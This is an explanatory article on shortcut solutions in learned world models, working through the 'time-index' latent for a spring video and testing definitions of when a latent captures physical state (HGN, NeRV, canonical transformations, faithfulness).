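# Shortcut solutions in learned world models: accurate reconstruction without the intended latent structure

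## World models, latent variables and the physics used to test them

A world model is a machine-learning model that infers an internal state from observations, such as the frames of a video, and predicts how that state and the observations will change. Engineers use world models so that a robot or game-playing agent can predict the effects of its actions before taking them. The internal state, or latent, is a set of numbers called latent variables. These variables get whatever meaning they have from training, so a model can predict its videos well while its latent represents something other than the state of the system on screen. Such a model has learned a shortcut, a solution that satisfies the training objective without the structure its designers intended.

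People use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, video generators, and models that jointly predict observations and actions, among other uses of the term. For models that carry an explicit latent forward in time, Zhu distinguishes the state, which belongs to the environment, from the latent, which a network constructs from observations. The two need not correspond one to one.

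### A video of a mass on a spring

*Hamiltonian Generative Networks* (Toth, Jaegle and colleagues, 2019) uses videos of a mass sliding back and forth on a frictionless spring, with the mass drawn as a soft-edged circle and the spring left invisible. The network takes frames of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each frame contains 3,072 numbers. Nearly all of these are redundant because the circle's position determines every pixel.

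A world model for this video needs an encoder, a network that maps one or more frames to a latent, and a decoder, a network that maps a latent back to a frame. It also needs latent dynamics, a learned rule that advances the latent from one time step to the next. To predict, the model encodes the opening frames once, applies the latent dynamics repeatedly without any new frames, and decodes the latent at each step. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. In the intended solution, the latent holds the position and velocity of the mass, the latent dynamics updates both as the spring's force would, and the decoder draws a circle at that position.

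Training compares each decoded frame x̂ with the true frame x. The usual measure is the mean squared error over the N pixel values of a frame:

reconstruction error = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

When training minimizes this error, or a close variant of it, the error is called the reconstruction loss. The latent affects this loss only through the frames that the decoder makes from it, so any latent that leads to the right frames gives an equally low loss.

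The spring also shows why an encoder usually needs more than one frame. When the mass passes the midpoint, the frame looks the same whether it is moving left or right, but the frames that follow differ. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had the same problem with videos of a pendulum and joined each frame to the next one, so that the input contained the velocity as well as the position.

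Researchers often test what a latent encodes by training a probe, a separate model that predicts a known physical quantity from the frozen latents. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), nonlinear probes recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%. Velocity errors were much larger for models trained on pixels than for models that received the physical state directly. This is roughly as expected, since a single frame does not show velocity.

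### Reconstructing frames or predicting latents

Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside the rollouts of their own world model, learns its latents in much the same way as the spring model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train the encoder, the latent dynamics and the decoder together, and use reconstruction of the inputs to shape the latents. On 14 tasks they blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from influencing the latents, and found that performance rested mostly on reconstruction. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced, divides the work into stages. It first learns to compress frames by minimising pixel error plus a term for perceptual similarity, then freezes the encoder and learns the dynamics of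 the resulting latents. (Its "shortcut forcing" objective is a technique for generating frames in fewer computation steps and has nothing to do with shortcut solutions.)

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns without reconstructing its input. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an encoder turns the current frame into a latent zₜ, and a predictor uses zₜ and the agent's action to estimate the next latent, ẑₜ₊₁. The prediction loss is ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², where zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next frame. The latent can therefore drop visual detail that is irrelevant to what happens next. But because the encoder produces its own targets, it could reach zero prediction loss by giving every frame the same latent. This failure is known as collapse, and JEPA training needs some safeguard against it. The approach works at scale. *V-JEPA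 2* (2025) describes an encoder of up to one billion parameters, trained on more than a million hours of video to predict the latents of masked segments, with a smaller action-conditioned predictor added afterwards for robot planning.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced reconstruction with latent prediction in a Dreamer agent and tested it on Crafter, a lightweight game modelled on Minecraft. The agent scored 16.2%, against a published 14.5% for the original, a gap that could easily be noise (p = 0.10). With neither signal, the score fell to 3.2%. On Crafter, then, the latents need one of the two signals, but which one matters little.

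The contents of the latents can differ much more than the scores. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares reconstruction and temporal objectives on data with a known underlying signal, using 100-dimensional latents. Training on reconstruction alone gave latents that were no easier to predict than the raw observations. Training on a temporal objective alone cut the errors on the signal and on the next latent by two orders of magnitude, but the frames decoded from those latents were very poor. Training on both objectives reconstructed frames almost as well as reconstruction alone, with nearly 50 times less error on the next latent. Good reconstruction and predictable latents are evidently separate properties.

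### Why researchers test on simple mechanics

The complete state of a spring is two numbers, its position and velocity, whereas nobody can write down the complete true state behind an hour of kitchen footage. A researcher can simulate the spring from its equations, store the state at every time step, render each state as a frame and train a model on the frames alone. The researcher can then check the model's latents against the stored states.

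Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, built 17 datasets on this plan, all with known equations of motion. They include springs, pendulums, molecular dynamics, learning in zero-sum games and a camera moving through a three-dimensional room. Most of the models compared share one encoder and decoder design and differ only in the latent dynamics. They infer a state from the first 5 frames of a sequence and must then produce the next 60. Systems that conserve energy suit this purpose especially well, because a model with the right dynamics should be able to run far beyond the length of its training sequences, and backwards in time.

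Ground-truth states had rarely been used to evaluate models before then. Botev and colleagues observed that earlier work on physics-inspired models with pixel inputs had judged them only by reconstruction quality, which may be a poor guide to the latent state or its dynamics. The latent state also can't be evaluated by simply subtracting it from the true state, because, as *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) points out, many coordinate systems describe the same physics equally well, and training on pixels does not favor the coordinates the experimenter stored.

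### Phase space and Hamilton's equations

Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's laws, is the natural framework for these tests. It describes a system by its positions q and its momenta p, where momentum is mass times velocity in simple cases such as the spring. The space of all pairs (q, p) is called phase space, and it has 2n dimensions when there are n position coordinates. Only one trajectory passes through each point in phase space, so a system's current point determines its entire past and future. Position alone is not enough to do this, as the two passes through the midpoint showed.

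The motion follows from a single function H(q, p), the Hamiltonian, which for these systems is the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the rates of change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Energy conservation comes with them. By the chain rule, dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt), and substituting the two equations makes the terms cancel.

For a spring of stiffness k and a mass m, the Hamiltonian is H = ½kq² + p²/(2m), the energy stored in the spring plus the energy of motion. Greydanus and colleagues set k = m = 1, which reduces it to H = ½(q² + p²). Hamilton's equations become

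dq/dt = p  and  dp/dt = −q

If the mass starts at q = 1 at rest, so that p = 0, the solution is

q(t) = cos t  and  p(t) = −sin t

Differentiating confirms the solution, since the derivative of cos t is −sin t, which is p, and the derivative of −sin t is −cos t, which is −q. In phase space the point (q, p) moves clockwise around a circle of radius 1, once every 2π units of time, and H stays at ½. A starting point off this circle gives a circle of a different radius, travelled in the same time. The identical frames from earlier occur at t = π/2, when the state is (0, −1), and at t = 3π/2, when it is (0, 1). These are opposite points on the circle with the same position q.

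Toth and colleagues used k = 2 and m = 0.5 for their own data, which gives H = q² + p². The trajectories in phase space are still circles, as they are when k = m = 1, but the system moves around them twice as fast.

### The Hamiltonian Generative Network

Greydanus and colleagues trained a network to represent H, mostly from measured positions and momenta. The Hamiltonian Generative Network (HGN) of Toth and colleagues starts from video, so it must also learn a phase space. Its training data for the spring consisted of 50,000 simulated 30-step trajectories with random starting states and some added noise.

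The encoder first takes a whole stacked sequence of frames and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a latent z. The model draws a sample from this distribution, and a small network turns the sample into the starting state s₀, which represents the system at the first frame. Toth and colleagues label half of the numbers in s₀ as abstract positions q and the other half as abstract momenta p. These labels are arbitrary at this point, and only the later stages treat the halves differently.

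The Hamiltonian network then maps a state (q, p) to a single number, which serves as the energy. The model uses the same network at every time step. The network's derivatives with respect to q and p supply the right-hand sides of Hamilton's equations, so this one learned function determines the latent dynamics.

The integrator uses those rates of change to advance the state in time steps of dt = 0.125. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies each rate by dt and adds the result to the state. On the spring with k = m = 1, this multiplies the energy by 1 + dt² at every step, so the energy more than doubles over one oscillation of about 50 steps. HGN instead uses the leapfrog method, which updates p by half a step, q by a full step, then p by the remaining half. From (1, 0), one leapfrog step gives (0.9922, −0.1245), while the exact answer is (0.9922, −0.1247), and the energy stays within 0.4%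 of its starting value however long the rollout runs. This form of leapfrog requires H to be the sum of a part that depends only on q and a part that depends only on p, which Toth and colleagues assume.

Finally, the decoder draws each frame from the position half qₜ alone, on the reasoning that a snapshot does not depend on how fast things are moving. Momentum can affect the video only by changing later positions.

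All the networks train together on a variational objective, the standard one for autoencoders whose latents are probability distributions. Training maximises

(1/(T+1)) Σₜ E[log p(xₜ | qₜ)] − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

where the sum runs over the T+1 frames of a sequence. The first term rewards accurate frames. Because Toth and colleagues fix the variance of the decoder's output at 1, it reduces to a scaled squared pixel error, that is, a reconstruction loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution (the posterior) departs from a standard Gaussian (the prior). It discourages the encoder from packing arbitrary detail into z, and it lets a user generate new videos by sampling z from the prior.

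The spring results give an early hint that models with similar pixel error can have different latent dynamics. Average pixel error in training was nearly the same for the version with leapfrog steps (3.84 × 10⁻⁴) and the version with Euler steps (3.67 × 10⁻⁴). But over a sample training rollout, the variance of the learned energy was 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ with leapfrog and 157 × 10⁻⁴ with Euler, so the Euler model's energy drifted about a hundred times more by this measure.

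HGN builds in more physics than most world models do, but its latent is still only loosely constrained. The latent must obey Hamilton's equations, but the function H in those equations is learned. The latent is also far larger than the problem requires. In the published architecture, s₀ is a 4 × 4 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 512 in all, while the spring's state consists of two numbers. Higgins and colleagues noticed that a latent could therefore satisfy Hamilton's equations exactly and track elapsed time, with a powerful decoder producing the right frame for each moment.

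## The time-index solution, worked through on a mass on a spring

Higgins and colleagues describe this solution as a way a model might "cheat". The latent has three positions, [q, q̇, t], where q̇ is the velocity dq/dt and t is time. Its three momenta are all zero, and the Hamiltonian is H = p₂. The numbering starts at zero, so p₂ is the momentum paired with t.

In that notation, q and p stand for both the spring's state and the entries of the latent. From here on, capital letters stand for the latent, with positions Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ and momenta P₁, P₂ and P₃. The Hamiltonian is then H = P₃.

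### From the Hamiltonian to a counter

H contains P₃ and nothing else, so Hamilton's equations give

dQ₁/dt = 0,  dQ₂/dt = 0  and  dQ₃/dt = 1

H contains no positions, so the momenta stay at zero.

Q₁ and Q₂ therefore never change. They must be the initial position and velocity, q₀ and v₀, which the encoder infers from the opening frames, although Higgins and colleagues write them simply as a position and a velocity. Q₃ starts at 0 and rises by one unit per unit of time. After time t, the latent positions are (q₀, v₀, t), and nothing in the latent oscillates.

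The decoder has to supply the oscillation. For the spring with k = m = 1, the position at time t is q₀ cos t + v₀ sin t, so the decoder must draw the circle at

Q₁ cos Q₃ + Q₂ sin Q₃

In the intended solution, the latent dynamics computes the cosine and sine one small step at a time, and the decoder only draws a circle at the position it receives. In the time-index solution, the latent dynamics only adds one to the time index at each step, and the decoder's weights contain the complete solution of the equations of motion.

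HGN's built-in physics does not prevent this. H = P₃ has the form that the leapfrog method requires, with zero as the part that depends on position. Each leapfrog step adds exactly 0.125 to Q₃, with no integration error. The energy, P₃, is always zero for every trajectory, although a real spring has more energy in a wide swing than in a narrow one. The energy variance that separated the leapfrog and Euler versions of HGN would therefore be zero. The KL term does not prevent this solution either, because in the original HGN the network between z and the starting state can output zeros for the counter and the momenta whatever z is.

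All the useful numbers are stored as positions because HGN's decoder receives only the positions. If the starting velocity were stored as a momentum, the decoder would have no access to it. With H = P₃, that momentum would also have no influence on any position, so two masses that start at the same place with opposite velocities would produce the same video. P₃ matters only through the derivative of H with respect to P₃, which makes the counter advance regardless of P₃'s value.

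This arrangement needs more than one position and one momentum, because the decoder would then receive only one number, which can't separately hold two starting values and a time. But HGN++, the improved version of HGN by Higgins and colleagues, has 32 latent numbers, 16 of which are positions. Higgins and colleagues found that 32 worked as well as larger sizes.

### Two moments with the same frame

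Higgins and colleagues trained on rollouts of 60 steps, each 0.125 units of time long, or 7.5 units in total. A spring with k = m = 1 has a period of 2π ≈ 6.283, so each rollout covers a little more than one oscillation. The table shows the true state at four moments for a mass that starts at rest at q = 1, along with the corresponding positions in the time-index latent.

| Time | Step | True state (q, p) | Time-index latent (Q₁, Q₂, Q₃) |
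|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.5 | 4 | (0.878, −0.479) | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| 0.5 + 2π ≈ 6.783 | between 54 and 55 | (0.878, −0.479) | (1, 0, 6.783) |
| 7.5 | 60 | (0.347, −0.938) | (1, 0, 7.5) |

At t = 0.5 and t = 6.783, the mass has the same position and velocity, so the two frames are identical and so is all the motion that follows. A latent that held the state would have the same value at both times. The time-index latent instead moves by 2π along its third axis, but the decoder maps both values to the same frame because cos 0.5 and cos 6.783 are equal. Both models reconstruct the frame correctly, so the reconstruction loss can't be used to tell them apart.

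The counter measures the time since the encoder last ran. If the encoder receives a clip that begins at t = 0.5, it outputs (0.878, −0.479, 0), which is a third latent for the same state.

### Storing a video in a decoder

Higgins and colleagues say the time-index solution requires a decoder powerful enough to memorise observations indexed by t. Networks that do this for a single video exist, and engineers use them for compression. The original, NeRV (Neural Representations for Videos), dates from 2021. In *Implicit Neural Representation for Videos Based on Residual Connection*, Hayami and Watanabe (2024) call NeRV an index-based method because its only input is the frame number. They contrast it with hybrid methods, which give the network features extracted from the frame by an encoder. Only index-based methods test the condition fairly, because a hybrid decoder receives a description of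 the frame it has to draw.

NeRV first expands the frame number into a list of sines and cosines at many frequencies, so that different frames get clearly different inputs. A small fully connected network processes this list, and a stack of convolutional layers enlarges the result in stages into a full colour frame. Training compares the output with the real frames of one video and adjusts the weights until the network reproduces them. The weights then serve as the compressed file. To show frame 200, the user runs the network on the number 200, without first decoding frame 199.

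Engineers measure reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Compression with Hierarchical Temporal Neural Representation*, reached an average of 36.96 dB on UVG, a standard set of seven high-definition clips. This corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 1.4% of the full range. Their network has 6 million parameters, roughly the number of pixel values in one frame, and reproduces clips of several hundred frames. For the original NeRV, *CWRNN-INVR* (2026) reports 31.32 dB on slightly cropped versions of the same clips, an error of about 2.7%. A video of one soft-edged circle at 32 by 32 pixels should be far easier to reproduce than any of these.

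So a decoder can store a video and look it up by time without necessarily learning anything about the motion. Zhu and colleagues think that networks of this type mostly haven't learned it. In their account, the networks memorise absolute pixel values along the time axis instead of tracking how things move, as a conventional codec would, and so they lose detail in fast scenes.

*Tree-NeRV* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) trained a time-indexed network on the even-numbered frames of each UVG clip and tested it on the odd-numbered ones. For a clip of a honeybee, filmed with a still camera, quality was almost the same as when the network trained on every frame (39.84 against 39.88 dB). For a clip of a jockey, in which the camera moves fast, it fell from 32.74 to 22.24 dB, about eleven times the squared error. The network could place the jockey in every frame it had trained on but did badly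 on frames only 1/120 of a second away. The spring example also has gaps between training frames, and the second matching moment in the table falls in one of them. But the mass moves so little in one step that a smooth decoder should fill these gaps easily.

There is also some theory on how large such a decoder has to be. Zhao, Asif and Ma (2024), in *PNeRV*, prove an upper bound on the number of parameters that a NeRV-type decoder needs to match a video to within an error ε:

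parameters ≤ d_out² × (O(diam K) / ω⁻¹(ε))^(d_in + 1)

Here d_out is the number of values in a frame and d_in is the number of inputs. K is the set of inputs the decoder must cover, and diam K is its width. ω⁻¹(ε) is how far the input can move before the frame changes by more than ε, so it is large for smooth, slow videos.

For the spring, d_out is 3,072. A decoder that receives only the position of the mass has d_in = 1, so the exponent is 2, and K is the fixed range over which the mass moves, however long the video is. The time-index decoder has three inputs, which raises the exponent to 4, and K grows with the length of the video. This is an upper bound, and a real network may need much less. But the bound is much higher for the time-index solution than for the intended one, which is one reason to doubt that training would find the time-index solution first.

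### One trajectory or many

A latent that encodes only time is enough for accurate reconstruction when the data contain a single trajectory, as in NeRV. The starting position and velocity are then the same in every training example, so the decoder can store them in its weights.

A decoder that receives only t fails once there is a second trajectory. Suppose one mass starts at rest at q = 1 and another at rest at q = −1. At t = 0 the correct frames show the circle at opposite ends, but the decoder must draw the same picture for both. The picture with the lowest squared error is the average, which shows two half-bright circles. The decoder therefore also needs an input that identifies the trajectory, which is why Higgins and colleagues include q₀ and v₀ in the construction. Their spring data sample starting states from a ring in phase space with radii between 0.1 and 1, so nearly every sequence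 has a new starting state. A label for each training trajectory would be enough to fit the training set, but it would be useless on a test trajectory.

The closest deliberate implementation of "constants plus a counter" is a video generator, *NeRV-Diffusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its trained encoder turns each clip into 128 tokens, which become some of the weights of a NeRV-type decoder. The decoder's other weights are shared across all clips. The decoder then produces each frame from its frame number. The tokens stay the same throughout the clip while the frame number changes, just as q₀ and v₀ stay fixed while t runs. However, Ren and colleagues supply the frame number from outside, and the tokens describe a whole clip, whereas q₀ and v₀ describe one instant.

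Sharing a decoder among many natural videos reduces accuracy. Ren and colleagues' largest model scored 41 on a measure of how far reconstructed videos differ from real ones (lower is better), while the best conventional system in their comparison scored 8.6. Padmanabhan, Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2026), in *TeCoNeRV*, used one network to predict decoder weights for unseen eight-frame clips, and reached 25.52 dB on UVG at a lower resolution, an error of about 5%. Decoders trained for hours on one video are much more accurate, but the comparison is unfair to the shared network because they take far longer to encode a video. When Padmanabhan and colleagues limited NeRV to an encoding time similar to their own method's, it reached only 19.92 dB.

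The videos of this spring differ only in two starting numbers, and the frames change smoothly with both, whereas natural clips differ in many more ways. If a shared decoder can handle street scenes with 5% error, it should easily be able to compute a formula as simple as Q₁ cos Q₃ + Q₂ sin Q₃. The condition on the decoder therefore seems to hold within the 60 training steps.

### Frames after the sixtieth step

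Higgins and colleagues go further and state that the time-index model would score perfectly on any reconstruction-based measure, including valid prediction time (VPT), the number of steps before a rollout's pixel error passes a fixed threshold. They compute VPT on trajectories of 256 to 1,000 steps. The counter rises by 0.125 per step, so it reaches between 32 and 125 by the end of these trajectories, but the decoder has trained only on values up to 7.5 (and down to −7.5, if training also runs backwards in time). The claim about VPT therefore holds only if the decoder also produces correct frames at times outside its training range, which memorising the training frames does not ensure.

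Ordinary networks are bad at continuing an oscillation beyond their training data. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that, far from that data, a feedforward network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) approaches a straight line, and one with tanh activations approaches a constant. The same argument covers leaky ReLU, which Higgins and colleagues used in the decoder of HGN++. If the counter goes directly into such a decoder, the circle cannot keep oscillating as the count grows. The theorems describe only the limit, so they don't establish how soon the frames go wrong.

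In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), recurrent networks that take their own predictions as input extrapolated reasonably well beyond the training range, as long as the signal's recent past reliably predicted what came next, as it does for a spring. The intended solution has the same advantage, since it applies the same rule at step 500 as at step 5, and the decoder still receives a position between −1 and 1, as it did in training.

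A decoder could avoid this problem by converting the counter into sines and cosines, as NeRV does with frame numbers. All the trajectories in the basic spring dataset have the same frequency, so if one of the sines matched it, the frames could stay correct indefinitely and the VPT claim would be true. *Generating Videos with Dynamics-aware Implicit Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes a time-indexed generator that produces frames outside its training interval, but a generator only has to continue a video plausibly, while VPT compares the rollout with what actually happened.

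The claim is therefore correct for an ideal decoder but doubtful for the one Higgins and colleagues trained. With a plain leaky-ReLU decoder, accurate frames 1,000 steps out would be fairly good evidence that the latent encodes something other than the time index.

### Whether a trained model has ever done this

Higgins and colleagues offered the time-index solution as a thought experiment. They did not report a model that learned it, and no later publication appears to report one either. The limited evidence from trained Hamiltonian models suggests that they do not learn this solution.

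Higgins and colleagues examined an HGN++ model trained on springs with varying masses and colours, and found seven latent numbers that carried information. One position and its partner momentum oscillated, following the true motion of the spring. The other five stayed constant during a rollout, and some of them encoded the colour or the mass, which really are constant.

They also tried penalizing differences between the rolled-out latent and the latent the encoder inferred at the same moment. A time-index model would incur a large penalty. In the table, four steps after the start, the rollout gives (1, 0, 0.5) and a fresh encoding gives (0.878, −0.479, 0). The penalty made no significant difference to training at any weight they tried, which is weak evidence that their models had no time counter.

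Laird and Clark (2026) address the question more directly in *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models*. They trained an HGN-style model on videos of a damped spring that random actions push up or down, then changed the size of the time step. They point out that good predictions at smaller steps cannot distinguish a model that learned the physics from one that memorised a smooth curve. They expected larger steps to be more informative, because a model with real continuous dynamics should fail there through integration error, and finer integration should correct the failure.

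The model was trained with steps of 0.4, and at larger steps its rollouts drifted out of phase with the true motion. Splitting each step into two removed most of the drift, and splitting it into four removed nearly all of it. A counter could not have produced this pattern, because it rises at a constant rate and leapfrog advances it exactly at any step size, so there is no drift for finer steps to remove. A time-index model would pass the large-step test without any splitting, provided that the total time stayed within the training range. The random pushes also rule out the simple construction, because the starting state and the elapsed time no longer determine the frame.

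Outside physics, at least one group treats reliance on time as a practical risk. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, from frames of a robot at work, how many seconds remain until it completes the task. If the frames come in order and at regular intervals, the correct answer falls by the same amount with each frame, so a model can infer much of it from a frame's position in the sequence. Such a model could miss when the robot fails or undoes its progress. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled eight frames at irregular times and shuffled their order during training.

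The closest case that anyone has measured involves a game-playing agent. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which show which parts of an image most affect an agent's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. Because the game is deterministic, this display is correlated with the agent's progress through a level. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the same reward to which they trained the agents that saw the whole screen.

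This agent learned to use elapsed time in place of the scene, which hurt it on new levels. It chose actions, whereas a world model predicts frames, and it read the time from the game's display, whereas the time-index model would have to build its own counter. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. Both improved rewards are still far below 5,000, so the timer accounts for only a small part of the gap between training and test. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll past as Sonic advances and so also track progress through the level.

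## What it means for a latent to capture the state

The time-index latent differs from the spring's true state, but so does a latent that stores position in centimetres when the simulator uses metres, and that is not a shortcut. A standard for capturing the state should therefore allow harmless changes in how the state is described but exclude the time-index solution. Researchers have proposed several standards, and some of them do not exclude it.

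### Relabelled latents

The range of harmless changes is very wide. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, wanted to discover equations of motion from synthetic video. Their model has an encoder, a decoder and latent dynamics U, which predicts each latent from the previous two. Suppose that the model is perfect, so that for every frame xᵢ with latent zᵢ

dec(enc(xᵢ)) = xᵢ  and  U(zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₁) = zᵢ

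Now take any invertible function f, however complicated, and replace every latent z with z′ = f(z). The model stays consistent if its three parts change to match:

enc′(x) = f(enc(x))

dec′(z′) = dec(f⁻¹(z′))

U′(z′ᵢ₋₂, z′ᵢ₋₁) = f(U(f⁻¹(z′ᵢ₋₂), f⁻¹(z′ᵢ₋₁)))

The new decoder undoes f before reconstructing the frame, so dec′(enc′(x)) = dec(enc(x)) = x. The new dynamics undoes f, applies the old rule and applies f again, which gives f(zᵢ) = z′ᵢ. Both models produce the same frames, so a loss computed on frames is the same for both.

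For example, with k = m = 1 and steps of 0.125, the spring's position obeys qᵢ = 1.984 qᵢ₋₁ − qᵢ₋₂, where 1.984 is 2 cos 0.125. If f(z) = eᶻ, the same rule becomes raising the last latent to the power 1.984 and dividing by the one before it. This predicts every frame, though it doesn't resemble the equation for a spring. Udrescu and Tegmark argue that training will find something needlessly complicated by default, because complicated solutions vastly outnumber simple ones, and they added terms to the loss that reward simple dynamics.

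So a latent can only capture the state up to some class of allowed transformations. If only the frames matter, that class contains every invertible function of the state. Even this generous standard excludes the time-index latent (q₀, v₀, t), because an invertible function gives each state exactly one code and this latent gives the same state different codes depending on when the recording began.

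### Changes of coordinates that preserve the physics

Invertibility is a weak requirement for a Hamiltonian model, because an invertible function may not preserve the form of Hamilton's equations. Take Q = e^q and P = p for the same spring. Then dQ/dt = QP and dP/dt = −ln Q. If some Hamiltonian K(Q, P) generated this motion, ∂K/∂P would be QP and ∂K/∂Q would be ln Q. Differentiating QP with respect to Q gives P, and differentiating ln Q with respect to P gives 0. These are the mixed partial derivatives of K, which must be equal if K is smooth, so no such Hamiltonian exists.

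A canonical transformation is a change of coordinates that avoids this problem: Hamilton's equations keep their form, with a suitable new Hamiltonian. For one position and one momentum, the test is a quantity called the Poisson bracket:

{Q, P} = (∂Q/∂q)(∂P/∂p) − (∂Q/∂p)(∂P/∂q)

The transformation is canonical if the bracket equals 1 everywhere, which means the transformation preserves areas in phase space. For Q = e^q and P = p, the bracket is e^q, so the transformation is not canonical. Higgins and colleagues use canonical transformations as their standard for a learned phase space, but also accept a constant factor, since a model may learn a rescaled version of the energy.

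Action-angle coordinates for the spring illustrate the idea. The angle is how far the system has travelled around its circle in phase space, and the action is the area of the circle divided by 2π. The angle increases at a constant rate and the action never changes. Neither coordinate oscillates, but together they describe the motion as well as position and momentum do.

### Time as a legitimate coordinate

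When k = m = 1, the angle increases by one per unit of time, so it is itself a time. The action of a circle of radius r is πr²/2π = r²/2, which is the energy. Writing t for the angle and E for the energy gives

q = √(2E) sin t  and  p = √(2E) cos t

The Poisson bracket, taken with t as the position and E as the momentum, is

(∂q/∂t)(∂p/∂E) − (∂q/∂E)(∂p/∂t)

= √(2E) cos t · cos t/√(2E) + sin t/√(2E) · √(2E) sin t

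= cos² t + sin² t = 1

Time and energy are therefore canonical coordinates for the spring. The new Hamiltonian is E, so by Hamilton's equations, t rises at rate 1 and E stays constant.

This is almost the time-index solution, which also has a position that rises by one per unit of time and a Hamiltonian equal to the momentum paired with that position. So a model has not necessarily learned a shortcut just because its latent contains a time, its latent dynamics only count up, or its decoder has to compute a sine.

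The time-energy coordinates and the time-index latent count time from different starting points. In the time-energy coordinates, t is zero when the mass passes the midpoint in the positive direction. The current state alone determines this value, called the phase. In the time-index latent, the count is zero when the recording begins. The table compares the two for recording A, which starts with the mass at rest at q = 1, and recording B, which starts 0.5 units of time later.

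| Time | True state (q, p) | Phase and energy | Time-index latent, recording A | Time-index latent, recording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.878, −0.479) | (2.071, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.878, −0.479, 0) |
| 0.625 | (0.811, −0.585) | (2.196, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0.625) | (0.878, −0.479, 0.125) |
| 6.783 | (0.878, −0.479) | (2.071, 0.5) | (1, 0, 6.783) | (0.878, −0.479, 6.283) |

The first and last rows show the same state, which has one code in the phase-and-energy latent but four in the time-index latent. An encoder could fix this by starting the counter at the current phase instead of at zero. The counter and the energy would then determine the state, so the latent would need two numbers instead of three.

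The phase is an angle, so it should return to 0 when it reaches 2π, but an ordinary latent variable in a rollout keeps rising, from 2.071 to 8.354 after one oscillation. Unless the model wraps the phase around or stores its sine and cosine, each state gets a new code on every oscillation. These codes differ only by multiples of 2π, so this fault is milder than that of the time-index latent, which has a separate code for every moment at which the recording could have started.

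Canonical transformations can also depend on time, and here the standard becomes delicate. Let t be the reading of an external clock, and define

Q = q cos t − p sin t  and  P = q sin t + p cos t

These formulas run the motion backwards and recover the starting position and momentum. Their Poisson bracket is again cos² t + sin² t = 1, and the new Hamiltonian is zero because neither Q nor P changes. In ordinary mechanics, the starting conditions plus a clock are therefore a complete description of a spring. Higgins and colleagues say in a footnote that they consider only transformations that do not depend on time. Without this restriction, their standard would allow something very close to the time-index solution.

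### Faithful latent world models

Most world models have no Hamiltonian, so they need a more general standard. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose one in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*. In their setting, the state sₜ and the agent's action aₜ determine the next state, and the state determines what the model observes. The encoder computes the latent zₜ from all the observations and actions so far. They call the model faithful if there is some number of opening steps after which any two trajectories, s with latents z and s′ with latents z′, satisfy two conditions:

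- **Dynamics equivariance:** U(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁.
- **State sufficiency:** if zₜ = z′ᵤ, then sₜ = s′ᵤ, for any times t and u.

Equivariance means that the latent dynamics predicts the latent that the encoder will compute once the next observation arrives. Sufficiency means that moments with the same latent always have the same state. The opening steps let the encoder infer quantities, such as velocity, that one frame doesn't show. Any invertible relabelling of a faithful model is also faithful.

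Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do not discuss the time-index solution, and nobody appears to have published a test of their definition on it, so the derivation here is new. Suppose the encoder reads the whole recording so far. It can compute v₀ = (q₁ − q₀ cos 0.125)/sin 0.125 from the first two frames, which show q₀ and q₁, and it can count the frames. After n steps it outputs (q₀, v₀, 0.125n).

Equivariance holds exactly, because one more frame leaves q₀ and v₀ unchanged and adds 0.125 to the count, as the latent dynamics does. Sufficiency also holds, because two masses with equal latents started in the same state and have moved for the same time, so they are in the same state now. The time-index solution therefore seems to qualify as faithful.

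This happens because sufficiency requires equal latents to imply equal states, but doesn't require equal states to have equal latents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe sufficiency as injectivity, which means that different inputs give different outputs. Injectivity would be enough if the latent were a function of the state, but it is a function of the history, and two histories that end in the same state can have different latents. None of the paper's appendices adds the missing requirement, and the time-index model would score perfectly on latent rollout consistency, the paper's measure of equivariance.

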